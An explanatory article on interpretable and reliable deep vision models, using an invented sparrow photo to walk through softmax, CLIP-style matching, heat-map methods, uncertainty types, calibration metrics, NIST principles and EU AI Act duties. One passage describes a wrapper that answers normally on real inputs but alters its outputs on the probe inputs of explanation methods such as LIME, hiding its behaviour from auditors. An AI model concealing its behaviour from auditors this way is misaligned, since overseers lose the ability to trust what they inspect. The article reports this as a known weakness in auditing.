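# Interpretable and reliable deep vision models, and how to explain them to non-experts

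## How a vision model reaches a decision

A deep vision model is a program that takes in an image and produces a decision about it, such as the species of a bird, whether a scan shows a tumour, or the answer to a typed question about a photo. It is a network of simple arithmetic units that learns its rules from examples instead of having them written by a programmer. Engineers run many labelled images through the network and gradually adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until the outputs mostly match the labels. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, dates the breakthrough to 2012, when such a network won ImageNet, then the field's best-known image-recognition contest, against programs that used hand-designed visual features.

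Vision models are now commonly used to identify wildlife. iNaturalist, a website and phone app where people record plants and animals, suggests names for what appears in its users' photos. iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026) reports that the January model covered 112,613 taxa, mostly species, with some larger groups such as genera. By July, iNaturalist (2026) had a newer model on its website and a slightly simplified version of it on phones. For a 2024 version, iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* estimated an average accuracy of 90.7% on observations left out of training. At that rate, roughly one suggestion in eleven is wrong, and users can't tell which from the name alone.

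This section uses an invented photograph and illustrative numbers to explain the steps. In the photograph, a small brown bird sits on a fence post at the edge of a marsh, half turned away, its streaked chest slightly out of focus. It is either a song sparrow or a Lincoln's sparrow, two similar North American species. The Lincoln's sparrow has finer streaks.

### From pixels to probabilities

The photo enters the program as a grid of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A photo 448 pixels square contains about 600,000 numbers.

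A neuron, the basic unit of the network, does a simple calculation. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. A layer is many neurons working side by side, and a deep network stacks layers so that each takes the outputs of the one before. The sheer number of these calculations makes the network powerful and hard to follow. ResNet50, a standard image classifier, has 25 million parameters, and a larger model called ViT-H has 632 million, according to Fel.

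Those two models are examples of the two main designs. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each filter is tuned to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine these patterns into larger shapes. ViT-H is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An operation called attention then computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch and mixes the lists using those weights. The sparrow's tail in one corner can therefore affect how the network represents the chest within a single layer, whereas a convolutional network usually needs several layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

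Near the end of this arithmetic, the model produces an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole image. *Clipstral* (2026) describes a current example, a vision transformer that the French company Mistral released in November. The model computes one list of numbers for each 28-by-28-pixel square, so 256 lists for the sparrow photo. It combines these into a single list by keeping the largest value at each position, then converts that list into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Similar images get similar embeddings, but none of the 1,024 numbers has a label that a person could read.

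A classifier then computes one raw score, or logit, for each answer on its list, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for answer $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the list has three entries, and the sparrow photo scores 4.0 for song sparrow, 3.6 for Lincoln's sparrow and 1.0 for house sparrow. The exponentials are 54.6, 36.6 and 2.7, which add up to 93.9. Dividing each by the total gives 58%, 39% and 3%.

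Softmax has two properties that cause trouble later. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all three scores changes nothing. They also add up to 100% for any image, so even a photo of a teapot would be classified as some mixture of sparrows. The 58% therefore has the form of a probability, but only a test on many photos can show whether birds that score 58% are song sparrows 58% of the time.

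Tracing one visual feature from pixels to logit is difficult even with full access to the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran classifiers on matched pairs of images, one with a cue such as a particular background and one without it. At each layer in turn, they replaced the internal numbers at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image. This undid most of the cue's effect on the logit in early layers but little of it in deep layers, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. This is roughly what people mean when they call a network a black box. Anyone with the parameters can inspect every multiplication, but nobody has an account of them short enough for a person to use.

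### Matching images to words, and answering in words

A classifier like the one above has a fixed list of answers. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, avoid this limit in two different ways.

A matching model scores how well an image fits each of several texts. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, established the usual design. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another turns each text into an embedding of the same length. The networks train on pictures paired with captions (the pool for *Clipstral* had about 7.6 billion pairs). Each training step adjusts the parameters so that an image's embedding moves closer to that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch.

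To identify the sparrow, a user types a short text for each candidate species, such as "a photo of a song sparrow". The model compares the image embedding with each text embedding by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It then multiplies each similarity by a scale factor learned in training to get the logits. If the three similarities are 0.280, 0.276 and 0.250 and the factor is 100, the logits are 28.0, 27.6 and 25.0. The gaps between the logits are the same as before, so softmax again gives 58%, 39% and 3%, even though the top two similarities differ by only 0.004.

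These models do well on the main subject of a picture and badly on small details. *Clipstral* reports 82.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without training specifically for it. It also introduces a test in which the right caption depends on one small detail in a very large photo, like the streaks on a distant sparrow's chest. On the full images, every model Mistral's researchers tried scored within ten percentage points of chance, while people scored 98.6%.

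An answering model writes a reply to a question about an image. According to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language Models* (2026), recent systems have gradually converged on one design, in which a pretrained vision network turns the image into embeddings and a pretrained language model generates text based on them. The vision network often comes from a matching model. For example, *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) examines a version of LLaVA, a well-known answering model, that joins CLIP's image network to the language model Vicuna. Newer answering models include Qwen3-VL and Kimi-VL, which *Kelix Technical Report* (2026) lists among the models that take in images at their original resolution.

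The language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, applies softmax, selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If asked about the bird on the fence post, it might write "This looks like a song sparrow". Each token in that sentence has a probability, but none of these is the probability that the bird is a song sparrow. For example, "looks" may have a low probability only because "appears" would have fit equally well.

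### Readable is one thing, right is another

A vision model is interpretable when a person can follow why it gave its answer. It is reliable when it performs as well as its job requires under the conditions in which people use it, and when its stated certainty is a fair guide to how likely it is to be wrong. The first part of this definition of reliability is close to that of NIST, the US standards agency, whose *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes the phrase "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure" from an international standard. NIST also separates explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its output means for the purpose at hand). *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2025) treats the two words as synonyms, which is simpler and loses little when the question is why a photo got a certain label.

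A model whose reasoning anyone can read can still be inaccurate. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photos covering 200 species. For each photo, a human annotator had recorded which of a long list of features were present, such as bill shape or wing colour. The classifiers received only these recorded features and never the image itself, so a person could read the entire input as a checklist. The best classifier named the right species for 37.5% of the test photos, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

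Errors in the checklists explain part of this result. A single paid annotator filled in each one, and some ticked features that the photo doesn't show, so 37.5% is not an upper limit for readable models. The result still shows that a description can be easy to understand but lack the details needed to decide, as with "brown wings, striped chest", which fits both sparrows.

High average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on the background. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset that combines birds from CUB with new backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A standard network trained on this set classified 97.3% of test images correctly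 on average, but only 60.0% for the worst combination of bird and background, where guessing would get 50%. The network had learned to use the background as a shortcut, which fails when a waterbird appears on land.

Large vision-language models still have this problem. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran CLIP on Waterbirds without further training and measured 74.5% accuracy on average and 51.3% on the worst combination of bird and background. SigLIP 2, a newer matching model from Google, scored 72.4% and 50.9%. Zaazou and Thomas raised accuracy on the worst combination above 90% by pasting each training bird onto many random backgrounds, training the vision network to give all the versions nearly the same embedding, and then fitting a small classifier on top. This fix requires someone to suspect first that the model is relying on the background.

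### Explanations built in, and explanations added afterwards

One way to get an explanation out of a vision model is to design it so that its decision depends on intermediate results a person can understand. A concept bottleneck model, for instance, first scores named features such as "striped chest" and then decides from those scores alone. Prototype networks compare parts of the image with typical examples kept from training. Kazmierczak and colleagues also include models that write out their reasoning before they answer, because the text offers hints about how the models work. That seems generous, since the written steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

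The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which applies a separate method to the finished model without changing it. The best-known kind is the heat map, a picture showing how much each part of the image counted towards the decision. A simple way to make a heat map is to cover parts of the photo one at a time and measure how much the model's output changes. If a grey square over the sparrow's chest lowers the song-sparrow logit from 4.0 to 2.5, but a square over the reeds behind the bird lowers it to 2.2, the reeds mattered more than the chest, and the model may be relying too much on the background.

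Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on models people already use. But the explanation comes from a second computation, which can misdescribe the first. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly reflects how the model reached its output. Building the explanation into the model reduces the risk of an unfaithful one but doesn't remove it, because a component may not measure what its name suggests. Saralajew and colleagues covered up the relevant body part in bird photos and found that the concept scores of one widely used design barely changed, which means its "wing" scores, for example, were not mainly measuring the wing.

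### Two reasons to be unsure

Return to the 58% and the 39%. The split could have either of two causes, and they call for different remedies.

The chest may be too blurred for the photo to show how wide the streaks are, and an expert would hesitate too. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, from *alea*, a Latin word for dice, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) explains. Or the photo may be clear enough, but the training data included too few Lincoln's sparrows for the model to learn the difference. This is epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge. More training photos should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not the uncertainty caused by blur. People often call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible for that reason, but *JUCAL* (2026) points out that an additional measurement can reduce it. Here, a second photo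 from the front or a recording of the song would do.

iNaturalist's rules make the epistemic kind concrete. A taxon enters the model once it has around 100 photos and 60 observations. A species below that line isn't among the possible answers at all, so the model can only offer some other name for it.

Softmax probabilities are poor at flagging such cases. *Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent uncertainty, quotes an earlier judgement that the spread of the softmax output reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. A blurred photo of a sparrow tends to produce evenly split probabilities, which is a useful warning, but a bird of a species absent from the training data may produce 97% for the wrong name.

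Uncertainty doesn't always divide cleanly into these two kinds. Suppose two versions of a model fit the training data equally well, but one is certain a bird is a song sparrow and the other is certain it is a Lincoln's sparrow. *Position* (2025), a separate paper about language-model agents, shows that accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other in a case like this. Epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if it means disagreement between the models, and close to zero if it means how many candidate models remain. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty belongs to neither kind. It isn't randomness, and no amount of further data of the same type removes it, but a single observation of another type does. For example, if a training collection has no young birds, a million more photos of adults would leave the model as unsure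 about a juvenile as before, while one labelled juvenile might resolve the uncertainty. The label therefore matters less than what would resolve the uncertainty, which could be a better photo, more training photos like the ones already collected, or evidence that the collection has never included.

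## What a system must satisfy to be both interpretable and reliable

"Interpretable" and "reliable" are too broad to test directly, so checking a vision model requires narrower criteria. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by NIST, proposes four for explainable systems. The system should give reasons for its outputs (explanation), the people who receive those reasons should understand them (meaningful), the reasons should match how the system reached the output (explanation accuracy), and the system should answer only within its intended conditions and with enough confidence (knowledge limits).

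### The four NIST principles

The explanation principle requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasoning, of any quality. An app that labels the fence-post photo "song sparrow" and adds "because of the streaked chest" satisfies it, even if the network didn't use the chest and the user doesn't know which streaks identify the species.

A system meets the meaningful principle when its intended audience understands the explanation, so whether an explanation is adequate depends on who reads it. An engineer looking for a bug may want logits and heat maps, while someone on a walk wants to know what to look for on the bird. More detail isn't always better. Phillips and colleagues cite the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which explains almost nothing about the weather but suits people who have to move at once.

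Explanation accuracy is NIST's name for what most researchers call faithfulness. It is separate from the accuracy of the decision. Suppose a model labels a Lincoln's sparrow "song sparrow" because of the reeds behind the bird. A heat map that highlights the reeds accurately explains the wrong answer, and is very useful because it exposes the mistake. A heat map that highlights the bird's chest would look more sensible but would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

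Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with two ways a bird classifier can exceed them. A user may submit a photo of an apple, which lies outside the system's domain, and the system should reply that it found no bird. Or the photo may show a bird too blurred to identify, so the confidence of the best answer falls below a set threshold. The system should then reply that it found a bird but that the image quality is too low to identify it. With a threshold of 80%, the fence-post sparrow at 58% would get the second reply.

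These two checks can still miss a sharp photo of a species absent from the training data, because the photo shows a bird and softmax may give a high probability to the wrong species. To stay within its knowledge limits, a system therefore needs a confidence score that drops for unfamiliar species.

People don't reliably meet the four principles either. Phillips and colleagues review psychological experiments in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made, and others in which people misreported which facial features they use to recognise someone. Jurors often misunderstand forensic scientists' explanations of evidence. People are somewhat better at judging how sure to be of a single decision, since their confidence predicts their accuracy better than chance. An expert birder's account of how they recognised a sparrow may be no more faithful than a heat map, so a model's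 written explanation may seem convincing because it resembles a human one without being faithful.

### What the principles leave out

Phillips and colleagues deliberately cover only explanation and treat accuracy, reliability and robustness as separate properties. A classifier could misidentify a bird and still give a clear, faithful explanation of its prediction. A full set of criteria needs at least three additions.

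The most obvious requirement is accuracy, the share of correct answers on images outside the training set. NIST advises developers to pair every accuracy figure with a test set that represents the expected conditions of use, and suggests breaking the results down by type of case. On Waterbirds, only such a breakdown revealed that the network relied on the background.

Robustness is the ability to maintain that performance when circumstances change. The main threat for vision models is distribution shift, a difference between the training images and those the model meets in use. A classifier trained on sharp telephoto pictures may do badly on phone photos taken at dusk, and the simplest measure of this is the drop in accuracy from one set to the other. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis,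 Castellani and colleagues, 2025) defines robustness as working correctly under uncertainty, and gives small changes to the input as an example. A model can tolerate a little noise in every pixel and still fail on a new background, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the change.

NIST also warns that accuracy and robustness can conflict. A model that does not use the backgrounds in Waterbirds loses a useful clue on typical photos but makes fewer mistakes on unusual ones.

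The third addition is stability, meaning that two nearly identical photos that get the same answer should get nearly the same explanation. If a camera takes two frames a fraction of a second apart, and the heat map jumps from the sparrow's chest to the fence post, a user has no reason to believe either map. Researchers test stability by adding faint noise to an image and measuring how much the explanation changes. According to Phillips and colleagues, one such study found that many heat-map methods react strongly to small changes in the input. Stability is not enough by itself, because a method that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be stable but useless.

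Later standards have taken up parts of this list. NIST's 2023 risk framework, now under revision, refers readers to the four principles for guidance on explaining individual predictions. IEEE, an engineering association, approved its own guide to explainable AI in February 2024, which covers types of method, their uses and how to evaluate them. In September 2025 ISO, the international standards organisation, published a separate technical specification with a definition close to the meaningful principle, in which explainability is a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour (ISO, 2025).

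The ISO document may be more permissive than NIST about faithfulness. Its March 2025 draft accepts two kinds of content in an explanation: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a justification, which gives enough information to choose the answer without assuming anything about what affected the system. "Lincoln's sparrows have finer streaks, and so does this bird" could be a good justification even if the model used only the reeds in the image. It tells the user something about sparrows, but it fails NIST's explanation accuracy principle because it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

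### Testing an explanation

The standard test of faithfulness for a heat map is deletion. A researcher blanks out pixels in order of the importance the map gives them, starting with the highest, and reruns the model after each step. If the map is faithful, the score for the original answer should fall quickly. For example, if blanking the top tenth of the sparrow photo lowers the song-sparrow logit from 4.0 to 1.5, while blanking a random tenth lowers it only to 3.8, the map has found pixels that affect the model's score.

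In the deletion test, the score may fall because a photo full of grey holes looks unlike anything in the training set, not because the model lost information it needed. Phillips and colleagues describe a remedy by Sara Hooker and colleagues, who removed the supposedly important pixels, retrained the model and measured its accuracy again. If accuracy hardly changes, the pixels weren't essential. But retraining produces a different model, which may rely on other clues, so the result is less direct evidence about the original. Researchers also check that a heat map changes when they scramble the network's parameters.

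A dishonest developer can defeat some of these checks. LIME, a popular explanation method, blanks out random patches of an image, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Phillips and colleagues describe a wrapper that Dylan Slack and colleagues built around a classifier. It left the classifier's answers on ordinary data unchanged but altered them on the modified inputs that such methods create, so the explanations concealed how the system treated real cases. An auditor who can only submit images and read the outputs could be misled in this way.

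The usual test of understanding is simulatability, which the ISO draft defines as people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information given. It has two common versions. In forward simulation, participants see a photo and an explanation and predict the model's answer. In counterfactual simulation, they see a photo and the model's answer and predict what the model would answer after a change, such as removing the streaks from the chest. The researcher compares their accuracy with that of people who got no explanation.

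The test photos have to include some that the model misclassifies. Otherwise, participants who can identify birds can name the correct species and appear to understand the model.

In a simulation test on house prices by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which Phillips and colleagues summarise, people predicted a model's output more closely when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the full display overloaded them. Other studies ask participants how satisfying or clear they find an explanation. These ratings are easy to collect, but they measure what people like, and someone can be satisfied with an explanation without being able to predict anything from it.

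### Testing a confidence score

In 2021 Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating knowledge limits and offered no measure for them. Three measures are useful here, each capturing a different aspect of a confidence score.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether confidence matches the share of right answers. The tester sorts answers into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

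$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert a_m - c_m \rvert$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in group $m$, $a_m$ is the share of them that are right, and $c_m$ is their average confidence. Zero is the best score.

Error-detection AUROC measures whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

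$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs ranked correctly} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{tied pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The third measure evaluates abstention, where the system declines to answer or passes the case to a person. The tester sets a confidence threshold, then measures the share of photos the model still answers and its accuracy on those photos. Repeating this at many thresholds gives a curve of accuracy against the share answered. If the confidence score is good, accuracy rises steeply as the model answers fewer photos.

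An invented example shows how these measures can rank the same two models differently. The models classify the same ten birds, and each gets eight right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, while Model B gives 0.95 to its right answers and 0.60 to its wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the 8 right answers | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.60 |
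| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Error-detection AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Result with a threshold of 0.90 | answers none | answers 8, all right |

All of Model A's answers fall into one group, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.80, so the gap is zero. Model B's answers fall into two groups. The eight answers at 0.95 are all correct, so their gap is 0.05. The two at 0.60 are both wrong, so their gap is 0.60. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16.

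AUROC compares each right answer with each wrong one, so eight right and two wrong answers make 16 pairs. Model A ties on every pair, and each tie counts as half, so it scores 8 out of 16, or 0.5. Model B ranks all 16 pairs correctly and scores 1.

Model A is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user find the two mistakes. Model B's scores identify both mistakes, but they are misleading if taken literally, because a user would expect six in ten of the answers scored 0.60 to be right and none is. Calibration and error detection are separate requirements, so a developer who reports only one may be hiding a failure on the other.

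Model B's fault is easier to repair. An engineer can lower the 0.60 and raise the 0.95 a little without changing the order of the confidence values, so AUROC stays at 1. In practice, choosing the new values takes far more than ten answers. Replacing Model A's 0.80 cannot help, because the new number will still apply to right and wrong answers alike.

ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If all ten of Model B's answers were in one group, the average confidence would be 0.88 and the accuracy 0.80, for an ECE of only 0.08. This halves the measured error because too little confidence in the right answers partly cancels out too much confidence in the wrong ones.

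Neither ECE nor AUROC replaces accuracy. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten and always gives a confidence of 0.10 has an ECE of zero. The two measures also don't determine the right threshold for abstention, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Being right 80% of the time may be good enough for birdwatching, but not for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

### Where the criteria conflict

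The more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to read. A complete explanation of ResNet50's answer would list all its parameters and every calculation that used them, and nobody could follow it. "It has a streaked chest" is easy to follow, but it leaves out the reeds and the 39% for Lincoln's sparrow. Phillips and colleagues compare this to a neuroscientist who describes a finding in full to a colleague, more simply to a student, and in another way to friends and parents. They accept that a simple explanation may lack detail, and they ask for flexibility in how researchers score its accuracy.

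That flexibility needs a limit, or any pleasant simplification would qualify. Phillips and colleagues cite one from Leilani Gilpin and colleagues, who say explanations can trade off readability against completeness as long as they don't hide the system's key limitations. By that standard, an explanation of the sparrow photo can leave out almost all of the arithmetic but must mention that a second species scored nearly as high.

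Offering more than one explanation also eases the conflict. An app could show one sentence by default and a heat map or a list of rival species on request. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system in which the user and the machine could question each other about an explanation. Models that answer questions about photos now routinely take follow-up questions, which helps readability but doesn't make the replies faithful.

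Phillips and colleagues note that clearly explaining a system's inner workings may also expose trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, and that someone could piece these together from many separate explanations.

### Whether readable models cost accuracy

Many researchers believe that interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones. They argue that a short list of rules can't capture as many patterns as a network with millions of parameters. Phillips and colleagues cite several reviews that describe this trade-off, and NIST's 2023 framework says that organisations might face it in some cases.

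Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this as a general rule. According to Phillips and colleagues, Rudin holds that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without first proving that no interpretable model is as accurate. Rudin's best-known argument against using a black box with a post-hoc explanation is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. Rudin also argues that people who can read a model can find and correct its mistakes, which may make it more accurate.

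Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the assumption that simple types of model are readable. Lipton's strictest test, simulatability, requires that a person can grasp the entire model. A decision tree with thousands of branches fails this test, while a very small neural network might pass. Kazmierczak and colleagues agree that a simple type of model stops being transparent once it has too many parameters. If so, the usual ranking, with decision trees at the readable end and networks at the accurate end, is partly wrong.

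Lipton and Rudin disagree about post-hoc explanations. Lipton accepts that they often don't show precisely how a model works but holds that they can still be informative. One such explanation is that a bird is a cardinal because it resembles cardinals in the training set. Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power for transparency without a good reason. A patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate of two diagnostic systems even if nobody can understand how it works.

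The case against Rudin's view is strongest for images. Rudin's best-known examples involve tables of data, such as criminal records, where each column already means something and a short rule can use it directly. A pixel value in the sparrow photo means nothing on its own, so a readable vision model needs a deep network to turn pixels into concepts before any readable step can begin. Kazmierczak and colleagues say that such models aren't transparent, though they contain components that people can interpret.

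For vision, the dispute is about how much accuracy a model loses when its decision has to pass through concepts people can name. Saralajew and colleagues got low accuracy from bird checklists, which suggests that the loss can be large, but not that it is inevitable. Rudin is right that nobody should assume a trade-off, but assuming there is none would be just as careless. The only way to find out for a particular vision system is to compare it with the best black box on the same task, as Rudin's own rule requires.

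### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turns some of these criteria into legal duties. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain uses listed in Annex III, such as some kinds of biometric identification, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices. An app that identifies birds falls into neither group, but software that looks for tumours in scans may well be high-risk.

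Article 13, as given in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", so providers have to make them both readable and complete, although these aims conflict. Providers owe this duty to the hospital that buys the scanner software, not to the patient.

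Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness. None of the three articles prescribes heat maps or any other explanation method, or sets a minimum score on a measure such as ECE.

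These duties were due to start for many systems in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them in July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

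According to the European Commission, some lighter duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, and deployers must inform people exposed to tools that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric features. Many of these tools are vision models. But telling someone that a system is analysing their expression doesn't explain what result it produced or why.

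Under the Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But it covers only systems under Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before then. Article 86 doesn't cover a patient whose scan was read by software that is high-risk only as a medical device.

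## Heat maps, computed afterwards or built into the network

Most heat maps look alike, with some regions of a photo highlighted. But the colours come from different calculations, so a bright patch can mean quite different things in different maps.

### What the colours measure

The simplest method uses gradients. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If a pixel on the sparrow's chest has a gradient of 0.02, raising its value by 0.1 would raise the song-sparrow logit by about 0.002. Training software already computes gradients by working backwards from the output, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel. The resulting map often looks speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps for many copies of the photo, each with a little random noise added.

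A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly, which can differ from how much the input contributed to the output. Suppose the logit rises by one point as the contrast of the streaks goes from 0 to 1, and then levels off. In a photo with a contrast of 2, a slight change in contrast doesn't affect the logit, so the gradient is zero even though the streaks added one point.

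Integrated gradients deals with this by fading the photo in from a baseline, usually a black image. It computes each pixel's gradient at every stage, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's value in the photo and in the baseline:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$S$ is the logit, $x$ is the photo, $\bar{x}$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (baseline only) to 1 (the full photo). In the streak example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the contrast of 2 gives 1, the full amount the streaks added. The numbers for all pixels add up to the photo's logit minus the baseline's logit, a property called completeness. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) applied the method to a vision-language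 model, using a black image and blanked-out text as the baseline and eight steps to approximate the path.

The choice of baseline affects the map. With a black baseline, a pure black pixel has $x_i - \bar{x}_i = 0$, so its score is zero even if it affected the model's output. The map can therefore understate the importance of dark streaks on a bird.

Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. For a photo 448 pixels square, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 produces a 14-by-14 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, one for each pattern the layer detects. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the logit with respect to these numbers and averages it over the grid, which gives one weight per pattern. It then multiplies each cell's numbers by the weights and adds them up. If a cell scores 2 on a pattern with weight 0.5, 1 on a pattern with weight −0.3, and 0 on everything else, its total is 0.7.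 Finally, Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero and stretches the grid over the photo. A high total means the cell contains patterns that favour the answer. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map may highlight the chest but can't separate one streak from the next.

Covering parts of the image requires no access to the network's insides. The map is easy to interpret because each number is the measured drop in the logit when that region is covered, such as the 1.5 for the chest and 1.8 for the reeds in the earlier example. But if either of two streaked patches is enough for the model, covering one of them changes little, and both look unimportant. The method is also slow, since a 14-by-14 grid takes 196 extra runs. Fel introduced a faster version that covers many random combinations of regions and works out how much of the variation in the output each region causes. It took half the computing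 time of the best earlier method.

### Heat maps for written answers

A model that answers in text computes new logits for every token, so each word can have its own heat map. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that people often just display the attention weights linking a generated word to the image patches, but that it is still hard to tell whether the word depends on the right part of the image.

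Many of the words a model generates have little to do with the picture. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that ordinary activation maps lit up more strongly for the word "with" and for a full stop than for the objects in the photo. *DEX-AR* (2026) addresses this by weighting each word by how sensitive it is to the image compared with the text before it, so words that follow mainly from grammar count for less in the combined map. In "This looks like a song sparrow", most of the weight should go to "song" and "sparrow".

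Models that reason in writing before they answer create a further difficulty, because the image may affect the answer only through the intermediate words. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an officer's cap influenced an answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". A method that counted only direct influence ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up every path raised it to 2nd.

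Their method, VTRACE, first estimates how much each token contributes directly to each later one. It subtracts the average contribution of all image tokens from each image token, and does the same for text, so that what remains is specific to the token. It then adds up the paths. Suppose a chest patch contributes 0.1 directly to "song" and 0.6 to an earlier word, "streaked", which in turn contributes 0.5 to "song". The indirect path is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the total is 0.4. If $W$ is the table of direct contributions, rescaled so that the largest is 1, and $\gamma$ is a factor that sets how much longer paths count, the sum over all paths is

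$$R = \gamma W + \gamma^2 W^2 + \gamma^3 W^3 + \dots = (I - \gamma W)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because a token can influence only later tokens.

VTRACE also corrects a bias towards text. In one case a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods put no image patch among the ten most important tokens, which included answer letters and punctuation. VTRACE masks the image, the text and then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are 6, 4 and 8, the image's fair share is the average of the fall from masking it alone (6) and the further fall from masking it when the text is already masked (8 − 4 = 4), which is 5. The text's share is 3. VTRACE then rescales the scores so that image tokens account for five eighths of the total. In the dog example, its top ten tokens included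 seven image patches.

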